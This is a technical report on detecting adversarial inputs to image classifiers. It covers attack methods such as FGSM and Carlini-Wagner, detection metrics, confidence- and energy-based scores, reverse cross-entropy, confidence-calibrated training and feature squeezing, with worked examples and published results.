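# Detecting adversarial inputs from a classifier's outputs, and how this compares with detection from its hidden layers

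## What a detector of adversarial inputs does and where it can look

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly, within a set limit, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the best-known case, in which the image classifier GoogLeNet correctly labels a photograph as a panda, then labels it a gibbon with high confidence once noise too faint for a person to notice is added. A defender can train the classifier to resist such changes, or leave it as it is and add a detector that inspects each input and rejects those that look tampered with. Some detectors use only the classifier's outputs, such as its confidence, while others read the activations inside the network. How well either kind works depends heavily on the attack and on what the attacker knows about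 the detector.

### From pixels to probabilities

An image reaches a classifier as a list of numbers. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard research set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. The network's first layer multiplies these numbers by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset and applies a simple non-linear function, most often ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The results are that layer's activations. Each later hidden layer does the same to the activations of the layer before it. With ReLU, layer i computes hᵢ = ReLU(Aᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where hᵢ is its activations, Aᵢ its weights and bᵢ its offset.

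At the end the network computes one raw score for each class. These scores are the logits, z. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier predicts the first class, and that class's probability, called the maximum softmax probability, is commonly used as the model's confidence. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits, not on their overall level.

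### How attackers build adversarial examples

Whether an altered picture still shows a panda is a question about human perception, which is hard to test at scale. Researchers therefore use distance from the original image as a stand-in. As *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) states explicitly, the attacker starts from an image x that the classifier gets right and looks for an image x′, within a distance ε of x, that it gets wrong. The attack is targeted if the classifier must assign x′ to one particular wrong class, and untargeted if any wrong class will do.

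Researchers usually measure the distance in one of three ways. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an L∞ limit lets the attacker change every pixel, but none by much. L2 is Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes. L0 is the number of pixels that differ, regardless of how much. Limits on these measures are not interchangeable. On CIFAR-10, for example, a common L∞ limit is 8/255, and changing all 3,072 values by that much gives an L2 distance of about 1.74. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, concede that none of the three perfectly measures how similar two images look to people.

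The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The attacker works out how the classifier's loss J, the training measure of its error, responds to each input value, and shifts every value by ε in the direction that increases the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

That attack takes a single step and is fast but rather crude. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps and clips the result back inside the limit after each one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) adds a random starting point and often several restarts. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

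Other attacks search for the smallest change that flips the predicted label. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) treats the decision boundaries, the surfaces where the predicted class changes, as if they were flat near the current image, steps to the nearest one, and repeats until the label flips. In practice it then overshoots by about 2%, so its examples lie just past the boundary. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) measures change by L0, the number of pixels altered. It ranks pixels by how much changing each would raise the target class's score at the expense of the other classes, and drastically changes the top-ranked ones.

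The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attacks come in versions for all three norms. For a target class t, the L2 version minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ(x′) − zₜ(x′), −κ)

The first term keeps the image close to the original, the second raises the target class's logit above the highest other logit, and a search over c finds the balance between them. The constant κ sets the size of the lead. At κ = 0 the attack stops as soon as the target's logit equals the highest other logit. At κ = 5 it aims for a lead of 5 logits, which makes the target e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as the next most likely class. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, call the κ = 0 results low-confidence adversarial examples and the κ = 5 results high-confidence ones, and the difference matters a good deal to any detector that uses confidence.

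Xu and colleagues measured that confidence for attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier whose average confidence on clean images was 92%:

| Attack | Norm | Success rate | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | L∞ | 85% | 84.9% |
| BIM | L∞ | 92% | 95.3% |
| CW | L∞ | 100% | 98.2% |
| DeepFool | L2 | 98% | 73.5% |
| CW | L2 | 100% | 97.9% |
| CW | L0 | 100% | 98.2% |
| JSMA | L0 | 100% | 43.3% |

So classifiers tend to misclassify BIM and CW examples with high confidence, and DeepFool and JSMA examples with lower confidence. Xu and colleagues had tuned the attacks towards high confidence where they could, reasoning that a defender could otherwise easily reject the examples. Confidence on FGSM examples varies especially widely. It averaged 64% for Xu and colleagues' ImageNet classifier (ImageNet is a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes), while Goodfellow and his co-authors had fooled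 one network on 89.4% of FGSM examples at an average confidence of 97.6%.

### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

Nearly every detector computes a score s(x) for how suspicious an input looks and rejects the input if s(x) ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold. The defender can set τ without having seen any attacks. Xu and colleagues chose the value that no more than 5% of clean images exceeded. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) similarly uses the 95th percentile of clean scores, computed separately for each predicted class. However, a threshold fitted to one set of clean images may reject a different share of other clean images. With their 5% target, Xu and colleagues' detector rejected 4.9% of new clean images for CIFAR-10 and 8.3% for ImageNet.

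A detector's detection rate is the share of successful adversarial examples that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. In *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021), attempts that leave the classifier's answer correct count towards neither rate. Catching these failed attempts can still be useful, since an attacker searching for a weakness may send many of them.

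Raising τ lowers both rates together, so one pair of rates describes only one setting of the detector. AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false positive rate as τ varies, summarises all the settings. AUROC equals the probability that a random adversarial input scores as more suspicious than a random clean one, and random guessing gives 0.5. But it averages over thresholds nobody would use. In one of Vashagh and Razavi-Far's tests on CIFAR-10, their detector had an AUROC of 0.65, yet at a 5% false positive rate it caught 2.7% of the attacks, fewer than the 5% that flagging inputs at random would have caught.

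Because most traffic is harmless, even a detector with good rates can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is adversarial, and that a detector has an 85% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate, about what Xu and colleagues reported for CIFAR-10. Out of 100,000 inputs, the detector catches 85 of the 100 adversarial ones and flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones, so about 1.7% of its alarms are real. On a test set that is half adversarial, as researchers often use, 94% of its alarms would be real. To make half the alarms real when 1 input in 1,000 is adversarial, the defender would have to cut the false positive rate to roughly 0.085% without losing any detections. A detection rate therefore means little without the false positive rate, and results at a 1% false positive rate are more informative than results at 5%.

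### What the attacker knows

All of these figures also depend on what the attacker knows about the detector. In a detector-unaware attack, also called a static or zero-knowledge attack, the attacker builds the example against the classifier alone, without knowing there is a detector. Carlini and Wagner consider this the weakest test and think any detector should pass it.

A detector-aware attack, also called an adaptive attack, tries to fool both the classifier and the detector. The attacker needs an x′ within ε of x that the classifier gets wrong and whose score s(x′) stays below τ. Attackers usually add the detector's score to the quantity that the attack minimises, then follow the gradient as before. This requires a loss function that gradient descent can minimise well. Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious loss often fails, which makes a detector look much stronger than it is.

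Both settings normally assume that the attacker can inspect the classifier's internals. In a transferred attack, the attacker cannot do this, so they train a substitute model, build adversarial examples against it, and send those examples to the real system. This often works because examples that fool one network tend to fool others trained for the same task. A transferred attack may ignore the detector or take account of it. In Carlini and Wagner's version, the attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but has to develop the attack on a copy they make themselves.

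Papers define "gray-box" differently, so a "gray-box detection rate" can mean quite different things in two papers. Aldahdooh and colleagues use the term for an attacker who knows the training data but not the model's architecture, and so has to build a substitute. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses it for everything between full knowledge and almost none, including an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights.

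### Output-based and hidden-layer detectors

This report groups detectors by what they use to compute a score. An output-based detector uses only the model's logits or probabilities, for one or several versions of the input or the network. Feature squeezing, which compares the prediction on an image with the prediction on a simplified copy, is output-based even though it runs the network more than once. A hidden-layer detector uses activations inside the model, before the logits.

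Grouping detectors by whether they use a classifier's outputs or its hidden layers matters in practice. Someone who buys predictions from an online service that returns class probabilities can run many output-based detectors, but would need access to the model itself to run a hidden-layer detector. Surveys usually group detectors differently. Aldahdooh and colleagues first sort them by whether the defender trains them on adversarial examples, and both of the resulting groups include output-based and hidden-layer detectors.

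Logits are the first borderline case, because they come from the network's last layer of weights and many services never show them. This report counts them as outputs because there is one per class and the probabilities determine them up to a constant added to all of them. That constant can be informative. Logits of 2, 1, 0 and 12, 11, 10 give the same probabilities, so only a detector that reads logits can distinguish them. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also class energy, a score that uses the whole logit vector, as output-based.

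One step further back the situation changes. The last hidden layer h yields the logits through a single matrix, z = Wh + b, and so may look like the same information in another form. It is a good deal more. Take a network with 512 units in that layer and ten classes. W maps 512 numbers to 10, so there are at least 502 independent directions in which h can move without altering any logit. An attack that leaves traces in those directions is visible to a detector that reads h and invisible to every detector that reads the logits from the same single pass. Detectors on the last hidden layer therefore belong with the hidden-layer family. (Whether attacks do leave useful traces there is an empirical matter.)

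Dropout is harder to classify. It switches off hidden units at random, normally during training. Feinman and colleagues proposed leaving it on at test time, running the same image through the network many times with different units switched off, and measuring how much the predictions disagree. The defender needs access to the inside of the network to do this, but the method is output-based because its score is computed only from the predictions. Xu and colleagues also group it with feature squeezing, under the heading of prediction inconsistency.

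*Learning to Verify* mixes the two approaches in the opposite way. Vashagh and Razavi-Far use patterns of hidden activations to construct difficult training examples for a second network, a verifier that begins as a copy of the classifier, and discard the patterns after training. The score is 1 minus the probability that the verifier gives to the classifier's chosen class, so the deployed detector is output-based. Another method, GraN, measures the size of the loss gradient at each layer. Those gradients depend on the layer's activations, so GraN is closer to the hidden-layer family, though it does not fit the definition perfectly.

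Some detectors belong to neither family because they use neither the classifier's outputs nor its hidden layers. Gong and colleagues trained a separate network to distinguish clean images from adversarial ones. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) describes a detector that uses CLIP, a model that maps images and text into a shared space, to score each image by its similarity to a fixed set of phrases.

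### Unfamiliar inputs and ordinary mistakes

Adversarial detection is closely related to two other tasks, but results from one task do not carry over to another. One of these tasks, out-of-distribution detection, looks for inputs unlike the training data, such as a photograph of a lorry sent to a classifier trained only on animals. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, describe this as a shift in meaning, because the right answer is not among the classes. An adversarially altered photograph of a panda still shows a panda, and of all the shifts they consider, adversarial examples stay closest to the training data. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) goes further and argues that adversarial examples with small perturbations should count as in-distribution. An out-of-distribution detector might therefore miss them.

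Classifiers also make mistakes when no attacker is involved. Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model was wrong on about 5% of clean test images, and their ImageNet model on nearly a third. If one input per 1,000 were adversarial, the CIFAR-10 model would make about fifty ordinary mistakes for every attack. Flagging one of these mistakes counts as a false positive under the definitions above, even though an operator might be glad to know about it. A score that responds to any uncertain prediction will therefore produce many false positives.

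The three problems nonetheless share many methods. Karunanayake and colleagues list the maximum softmax probability, energy, and a distance measured in the hidden layers among the simpler out-of-distribution detectors. They also note that some methods handle both unfamiliar and adversarial inputs if the defender changes the settings for each.

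## Thresholds on the model's confidence

The detectors that need the least computation use only the logits or probabilities from a single run of the classifier. They reduce these to one number and reject the input if that number indicates too little confidence.

### Four scores from one set of logits

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, maxᵢ pᵢ, where a low value is suspicious. Entropy takes the other classes into account as well:

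H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy, H, is zero when one class has all the probability, and reaches its maximum, log K for K classes, when all classes are equally probable. Some researchers instead use the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far the probabilities are from uniform. This equals log K − H, so it ranks inputs in the reverse order. The margin is the difference between the two highest class probabilities or logits.

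With only two classes, these three scores always rank inputs in the same order of suspicion, but with more classes their rankings can differ. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 have the same maximum as 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but the first set is more suspicious by margin (0.2 against 0.4) and the second by entropy (0.95 against 0.67). In principle the margin suits adversarial examples slightly better, because an image just past a decision boundary has two classes nearly tied, regardless of how the remaining probability is spread.

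Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that also registers the overall level of the logits:

E = −log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

Here a high value is suspicious. Two sets of three logits show what energy adds:

| Logits | Maximum probability | Entropy | Margin in logits | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 1 | 0.94 | 0.27 | 3 | −5.07 |
| 12, 9, 8 | 0.94 | 0.27 | 3 | −12.07 |

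The second set is the first with 7 added to every logit. This leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy E by 7. In general, log maxᵢ pᵢ = E + maxᵢ zᵢ, so the confidence doesn't depend on the overall level of the logits, while the energy does. Liu and colleagues report a CIFAR-10 network that was almost equally confident about a CIFAR-10 photograph (1.00) and a picture of a house number (0.99), although it had no class for house numbers. The energies were −11.19 for the photograph and −7.11 for the house number.

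Energy did better on average than the maximum softmax probability across six collections of unfamiliar images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the network wrongly accepted 51% of unfamiliar images with the maximum softmax probability and 33% with energy. AUROC rose only slightly, from 0.909 to 0.919, and energy had the lower AUROC on two of the six collections.

Liu and colleagues argue that energy works because training lowers it for familiar images. This argument is somewhat loose, because the usual training loss, −log of the correct class's probability, does not change if every logit rises by the same amount. The loss therefore does not directly fix the overall level of the logits, which energy measures. Whether familiar images end up with lower energy has to be tested by experiment.

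*TriScore* (2026) still uses energy to find unfamiliar inputs, but adjusts for the fact that some classes get systematically higher logits than others, whatever the image. Without this adjustment, an image can have low energy merely because it resembles one of those classes. The method subtracts each class's average logit on familiar data before computing the energy. Energy has a more basic problem with adversarial inputs, because the largest logit dominates the sum. An attacker who raises the target class's logit therefore also lowers the energy, which makes the image look more familiar.

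### A baseline for mistakes and unfamiliar inputs

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the maximum softmax probability as a simple baseline for detecting ordinary misclassifications and inputs unlike the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel covered adversarial examples in a separate paper.

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the maximum probability on images, text and speech. It separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.93 on CIFAR-10, 0.87 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and 0.82 on judging whether film reviews were favourable. It separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. The weakest result was 0.61, for a network trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text and then given text from blogs. They also tried the divergence from uniform, and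 its results closely tracked those of the maximum probability.

A threshold on confidence can work as long as the scores rank inputs correctly, even if a confidence of 90% does not correspond to a 90% chance of being right. The CIFAR-10 network's wrong answers had an average confidence of 80%. A network for handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, but the AUROC for noise against digits was still 0.90 because real digits usually scored even higher.

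One of the speech experiments is more relevant to adversarial detection. Hendrycks and Gimpel added background noise to recordings, which raised a network's error rate only from 29.7% to 30.4%. Using the network's confidence to detect these recordings and some Chinese speech gave an average AUROC of 0.80, whereas an added module that used the network's internal representations averaged 0.97. Confidence measures how clearly the network favours one class, and an input can be abnormal without lowering it.

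### Attacks that stop just past the boundary

At the boundary between two classes, their logits are equal, so neither class can have more than half of the probability. Suppose an attacker starts from an image with logits of 5, 2 and 1 and stops as soon as the second class wins, at logits of 3.5, 3.6 and 1. The winning class then has a probability of 0.51, whereas the original answer had 0.94. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) points out that examples which stop at around 50% are often easy to distinguish from clean images for this reason. A slight further change may also restore the original answer, as Wiyatno and colleagues note of CW examples made with κ = 0.

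Xu and colleagues measured average confidence on CIFAR-10 for clean images and for adversarial examples from several attacks. Clean images averaged 92%. JSMA and DeepFool examples averaged well below that, so a threshold should catch most JSMA examples and some DeepFool ones, though the averages don't show how many. BIM and CW examples averaged more than 92%, so a threshold that rejects low-confidence inputs would tend to reject clean images before it rejected these examples.

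How well a confidence threshold separates adversarial images from clean ones also depends on the task. Xu and colleagues' ImageNet classifier had an average confidence of only 75% on clean images. It averaged 80% on DeepFool examples and 76% on examples from the L2 version of CW, so even attacks that search for the smallest change left it at least as confident as it was on clean images. On handwritten digits, average confidence was 99.4% for clean images and 75% for JSMA examples. Confidence thresholds look best on easy classification problems, which matters because researchers test so many detectors on digits and CIFAR-10.

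### Attackers who choose the confidence

The constant κ in the CW attack gives the attacker direct control over confidence. If the target class leads by κ logits, every other class has at most e^−κ times its probability. With K classes, the target's probability is therefore at least

1 / (1 + (K − 1)e^−κ)

For ten classes, the guaranteed confidence is 10% at κ = 0, 69% at κ = 3 and 94% at κ = 5. The actual confidence is usually higher, because the other classes rarely all tie for second place. A κ of about 4.65 guarantees 92%, the average confidence on clean CIFAR-10 images.

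Carlini and Wagner introduced κ mainly to make adversarial examples transfer from one network to another. In their tests on handwritten digits, the share that transferred rose steadily from κ = 0 to κ = 20 and then levelled off near 100%. So an attacker without access to the real model already has a reason to choose a high κ, which also gets the examples past a confidence threshold.

Values of κ cannot be compared between networks because they depend on the scale of the logits. Carlini and Wagner studied defensive distillation, a training method that made the logits about a hundred times larger at the setting they used. On such a network, a lead of 5 logits is small relative to the usual gaps, but it still gives at least 94% confidence.

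An attacker can often make the model much more confident in an adversarial image by changing the image only moderately more. Carlini and Wagner found that on a straight line from the original image to the adversarial one, the target class's logit rises almost linearly, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve. Suppose that the correct class starts with a lead of 6 logits and that the lead shrinks at a steady rate as the change grows. If the two classes tie after a change of size d, then after a change of 1.5d the target leads by 3 logits and has a probability of 95%, provided no other class is close. The 50% larger change turns an image that a threshold would easily reject into one that the model classifies with more confidence than the average clean image.

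In *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Pang, Du and colleagues (2017) measured how well a network's confidence separates CW adversarial examples from clean images on CIFAR-10. The AUROC was 0.995 for ordinary CW examples. It fell to 0.00 when they raised κ, the attack's confidence parameter, to 10, so the network's confidence was higher on practically every adversarial image than on practically every clean one.

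A defender could then reject images that the model classifies too confidently. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) does this with a threshold on the logits, intended to catch "over-optimized" adversarial examples. But this only catches attacks that push the confidence too high. *ML-LOO* (2019) describes a simple way to evade it, in which the attacker draws κ at random from the odd numbers between 1 and 29 for each image. The adversarial images then have a spread of confidence comparable to that of the clean ones, so neither a lower nor an upper threshold can do much to detect them.

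Attackers can also use the threshold to guide their search. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018), which describes an addition to a software library of attacks, recommends that an attacker who knows the threshold spend computing time on the images whose wrong answers still have confidence below it. If two candidates both fool the classifier, the attacker keeps the one with the more confident wrong answer.

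### Does imitating clean images cost image quality?

In *Early Methods*, Hendrycks and Gimpel accept that an attacker can imitate clean softmax outputs, but argue that doing so must make the image worse. To test this, they measured how far the softmax outputs for correctly classified CIFAR-10 images diverged from uniform, then required each adversarial image to have a divergence close to the clean average. They enforced this by adding a penalty to the attack's loss that grew without limit as the divergence approached the edge of the permitted range. The attack could take up to 1,000 steps.

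| Permitted distance from the clean average | L2 change | L∞ change | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.43 | 0.081 | 100% |
| 1 standard deviation | 1.38 | 0.103 | 83% |
| 1/2 standard deviation | 1.08 | 0.101 | 63% |
| 1/4 standard deviation | 2.82 | 0.153 | 70% |

Imitation made this attack less reliable and its changes larger, but these results reflect the attack's weakness more than the difficulty of meeting the confidence limits. Any image that satisfies the quarter-deviation limit also satisfies the half-deviation limit, so a good search could not succeed more often under the stricter limit. This search succeeded 70% of the time under the quarter-deviation limit and 63% under the half-deviation limit, so it must have missed solutions. It was crude even without either limit, changing some pixel values by 0.081, or about 21/255, when changes to CIFAR-10 images are commonly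 limited to 8/255.

A better optimiser can reach high confidence with a small change to the image. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the L2 version of CW reached an average confidence of 97.9% on CIFAR-10 with an average L2 change of 0.29, less than Hendrycks and Gimpel's attack needed even with no limit. The networks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it counts against Hendrycks and Gimpel's argument. An attacker also needs only high enough confidence to get past a threshold, and does not have to reproduce the clean distribution.

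*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) found that confidence is just as easy to manipulate on unfamiliar images. Fort used a large network trained on CIFAR-100, whose confidence separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.94. Altering 128 of the CIFAR-10 images to raise the network's confidence in them, with no pixel value changed by more than 1/255, lowered the AUROC to 0.27. A distance measured in the last hidden layer was only slightly more robust, and an attack aimed at it lowered its AUROC from 0.98 to 0.41. The network enlarged every image to 384 × 384 pixels, which gave the attacker far more values to change than in an ordinary CIFAR image, but a change of 1/255 is still very hard to see.

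The claim in *Early Methods* is true of one weak attack but not in general. Hendrycks and Gimpel concede in their conclusion that attackers can already bypass the softmax detector, and they hope that combinations of detectors will work better.

An attacker may have to change an image's apparent class to get a high-confidence prediction, but only if the defender has trained the network for this purpose. *Improved Network Robustness with Adversary Critic* (2018) reports an experiment in which paid annotators labelled adversarial images that the model classified as confidently as the originals. Attacks on an undefended network left the apparent class unchanged, while high-confidence attacks on a network with the paper's own defence changed the class people saw.

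### Reverse cross-entropy

Ordinary training raises the probability of the correct class, but its loss does not depend on how the network divides the remaining probability among the wrong classes. Pang and colleagues proposed reverse cross-entropy, which also makes the network divide it evenly. They first train the network on reversed labels, with 0 for the correct class and 1/(K − 1) for each of the others, where K is the number of classes. The network learns to give the correct class the lowest logit and the others roughly equal ones. Flipping the sign of every logit then produces a normal classifier that is confident in the correct class and gives the wrong classes roughly equal probabilities. Mixing a uniform distribution into ordinary labels would also even out the wrong classes, but it would train the network to be less than fully confident in the correct class.

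Evenness among the classes the network did not predict might help a defender. Suppose a ten-class network gives a clean image a probability of 0.91 for "dog" and 0.01 for every other class. An attacker who wants the network to predict "cat" raises only that class's probability. Just past the boundary, "cat" and "dog" each have nearly half of the probability, so "dog" has almost all of the probability among the classes the network did not predict. A defender can detect this by rescaling the probabilities of those classes to sum to 1 and computing their entropy, which is low here. If the attacker keeps the probabilities even, all nine wrong classes have to rise together, and they reach the probability of "dog" only when every class is at 0.1. A confidence threshold would reject an image with such a low top probability.

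The reasoning applies to images near the boundary, and the results on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. The table gives AUROCs for confidence after both kinds of training, and for evenness after reverse training. The least-likely-class attack is a version of BIM that targets the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

| Attack | Confidence, ordinary training | Confidence, reverse training | Evenness, reverse training |
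|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| BIM | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Least-likely-class | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| JSMA | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.92 |
| CW | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.95 |
| CW, κ = 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.54 |

Reverse training did not reduce accuracy (the error rate was 7.0%, against 7.1% with ordinary training), and it made confidence much more useful for detecting FGSM and the least-likely-class attack. It did not make confidence any better at detecting BIM or high-confidence CW, and evenness was close to chance on high-confidence CW. Pang and colleagues' proposed detector does better, with AUROCs of 1.00 on BIM and 0.92 on high-confidence CW, but it measures how close an image lies to training images in the last hidden layer. The same hidden-layer score already reached 1.00 and 0.75 with ordinary training. Most of the method's success on confident attacks therefore comes from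 information that the softmax outputs do not contain.

### Confidence-calibrated adversarial training

*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) trains a network's confidence directly against attacks. Standard adversarial training uses adversarial examples with their correct labels, and trains the network to predict those labels confidently anywhere within the attack limit ε. Stutz and colleagues suspect that this is why it generalises badly. Confident predictions are hard to extend sensibly beyond the region covered in training, and attackers often find new adversarial examples just outside that region.

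Their method teaches the network to become unsure instead. Half of each training batch consists of clean images with ordinary labels. For the rest, the method searches within an L∞ limit of ε for the change δ that gives some wrong class the highest possible probability. The network then trains on a label that mixes the correct answer, with weight λ, and a uniform distribution, with weight 1 − λ, where

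λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^ρ

With ρ = 10, as in the paper, confidence has to fall steeply. At a tenth of the limit ε, λ is 0.35, which for ten classes gives the correct class a target probability of 0.41. At half the limit, λ is about 0.001 and the target is almost uniform. The hope is that the network will keep giving uniform answers beyond ε and for other kinds of change, since "don't know" is a reasonable answer there.

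At test time, inputs are rejected if the network's confidence falls below a threshold. Stutz and colleagues set the threshold to accept 99% of correctly classified clean images, which limits false alarms to 1% rather than the usual 5%. Their attacks used full knowledge of the defence to maximise confidence in a wrong answer. They measured the share of test images for which any attack found a wrong answer that passed the threshold, counting only images that could pass it, clean or attacked. A lower share is better, and all the networks could reject inputs in the same way. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

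| Data and training | L∞ 0.03 (used in training) | L∞ 0.06 | L2 2 | L0 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ordinary | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 83.7% |
| SVHN, adversarial | 56.0% | 88.4% | 99.4% | 73.6% |
| SVHN, confidence-calibrated | 39.1% | 53.1% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 62.7% | 93.7% | 98.4% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-10, confidence-calibrated | 68.4% | 92.4% | 52.2% | 23.0% |

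The rows for ordinary training show that a confidence threshold alone gives little protection once the attacker maximises confidence. Calibrated training helped most against kinds of change that were absent from training, such as L2 and L0 attacks. On CIFAR-10 it was slightly worse than adversarial training at the L∞ limit used in training, and at twice that limit both failed on more than nine images in ten. However, calibrated training reduced accuracy less than adversarial training did. Before any rejection, its error rate on clean CIFAR-10 images was 10.1%, compared with 8.3% for ordinary training and 16.6% for adversarial training.

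The clearest success was on random-noise images that the attacker had altered to raise the network's confidence. The calibrated CIFAR-10 network accepted none of them, while the network with ordinary training accepted 83% and the one with adversarial training accepted 75%. Stutz and colleagues also compared their method with two hidden-layer detectors on a conventionally trained network. The detectors had error rates of 94% and 99% on CIFAR-10 at the L∞ limit of 0.03, although they were tested on only two of the seven attacks. The calibrated network had an advantage because it was trained against an attacker who targeted its score.

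Thorough testing matters more for this defence than for standard adversarial training. On SVHN, Stutz and colleagues ran seven attacks with 84 restarts in total and kept the worst result for each image. On the adversarially trained network, the best single run gave an error rate of 52.1%, close to the 56.0% for all the runs combined. On the calibrated network, the best single run gave 23.6%, against 39.1% combined, so that run alone would have missed about 40% of the errors. The combined figure is still a lower bound, because a stronger attack could only raise it.

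## Comparing predictions before and after a change to the input or the network

An attacker can evade a confidence threshold by making the classifier confident in a wrong answer. But that answer depends on a precise pattern of small changes to the image, so it may change if the defender blurs the image, adds noise or switches off part of the network. The right answer on a clean photograph should usually stay the same. Several output-based detectors therefore run the classifier more than once, with a small change to the input or the network between runs, and compute their score from how the predictions shift.

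### Feature squeezing step by step

Xu and colleagues argue that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs, and that the excess gives attackers more ways to construct adversarial inputs. They use three kinds of squeezer, each of which removes some of that detail, so that many slightly different images become the same simpler one.

Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to a coarser scale. For a value v between 0 and 1, reduction to b bits computes

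Q(v) = round((2ᵇ − 1) · v) / (2ᵇ − 1)

At 1 bit, every value becomes 0 or 1, with the cutoff at 0.5. At 4 bits, there are 16 levels, 0.067 apart. A rise from 0.41 to 0.43 disappears because both values round to 0.40, but a rise from 0.43 to 0.44 grows to 0.067 because 0.44 rounds up to 0.467.

Rounding works best on MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 greyscale handwritten digits, because most of its pixels are close to black or white. If an attacker raises a value from 0.1 to 0.4, 1-bit rounding still returns it to 0. Pixel values in photographs vary across the whole range, so rounding doesn't shrink the average change. If an attacker adds 0.008 to values spread evenly between the 4-bit levels, about one value in eight jumps by 0.067 after rounding and the rest don't change, so the average change is still 0.008. On photographs, rounding probably helps more by breaking up the attacker's pattern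 than by erasing it.

Median smoothing slides a small window over the image and replaces each pixel with the median of the values in it. This removes a lone white pixel among dark neighbours but keeps the edges of objects fairly sharp. Non-local means searches a wider area for patches that resemble the one around each pixel, and replaces that patch with their average. Averaging tends to cancel out noise but preserves edges, because the similar patches share them.

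The detector runs the classifier on the original image x and on each squeezed copy x̃, and measures the L1 distance between the two probability vectors:

d = Σᵢ |pᵢ(x) − pᵢ(x̃)|

The distance is 0 if the predictions are identical, and 2 if each gives all its probability to a different class. The detector's score is the largest distance over all the squeezers. Xu and colleagues chose the maximum because a defender doesn't know which attack to expect, and the squeezer that undoes the attack should produce the largest distance. But the maximum also picks out whichever squeezer damages a clean image most. They set the threshold using only clean images.

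Here is how this might work for two pictures of a cat, one clean and one altered so that the classifier sees a dog:

| Version of the image | Cat | Dog | Ship | Distance from the original's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, original | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | |
| Clean, 5-bit | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Clean, median | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Adversarial, original | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.03 | |
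| Adversarial, 5-bit | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Adversarial, median | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.50 |

The clean image scores 0.20 and the adversarial one 1.50. With the threshold of 1.14 that Xu and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, the detector accepts the first and rejects the second. A confidence threshold would have done the reverse, since the classifier is more confident about the dog.

The L1 distance is twice the amount of probability that moves between classes, so with a threshold of 1.14, the detector flags an image only if more than 57% of the probability moves. It can therefore miss an adversarial image even when squeezing changes the predicted class. For example, if the classifier gives an adversarial image 0.52 for dog and 0.48 for cat, and squeezing restores the correct prediction of cat with probability 1, the distance is only 1.04 and the detector accepts the image. A confidence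 threshold would easily catch this image, so the two methods complement each other here.

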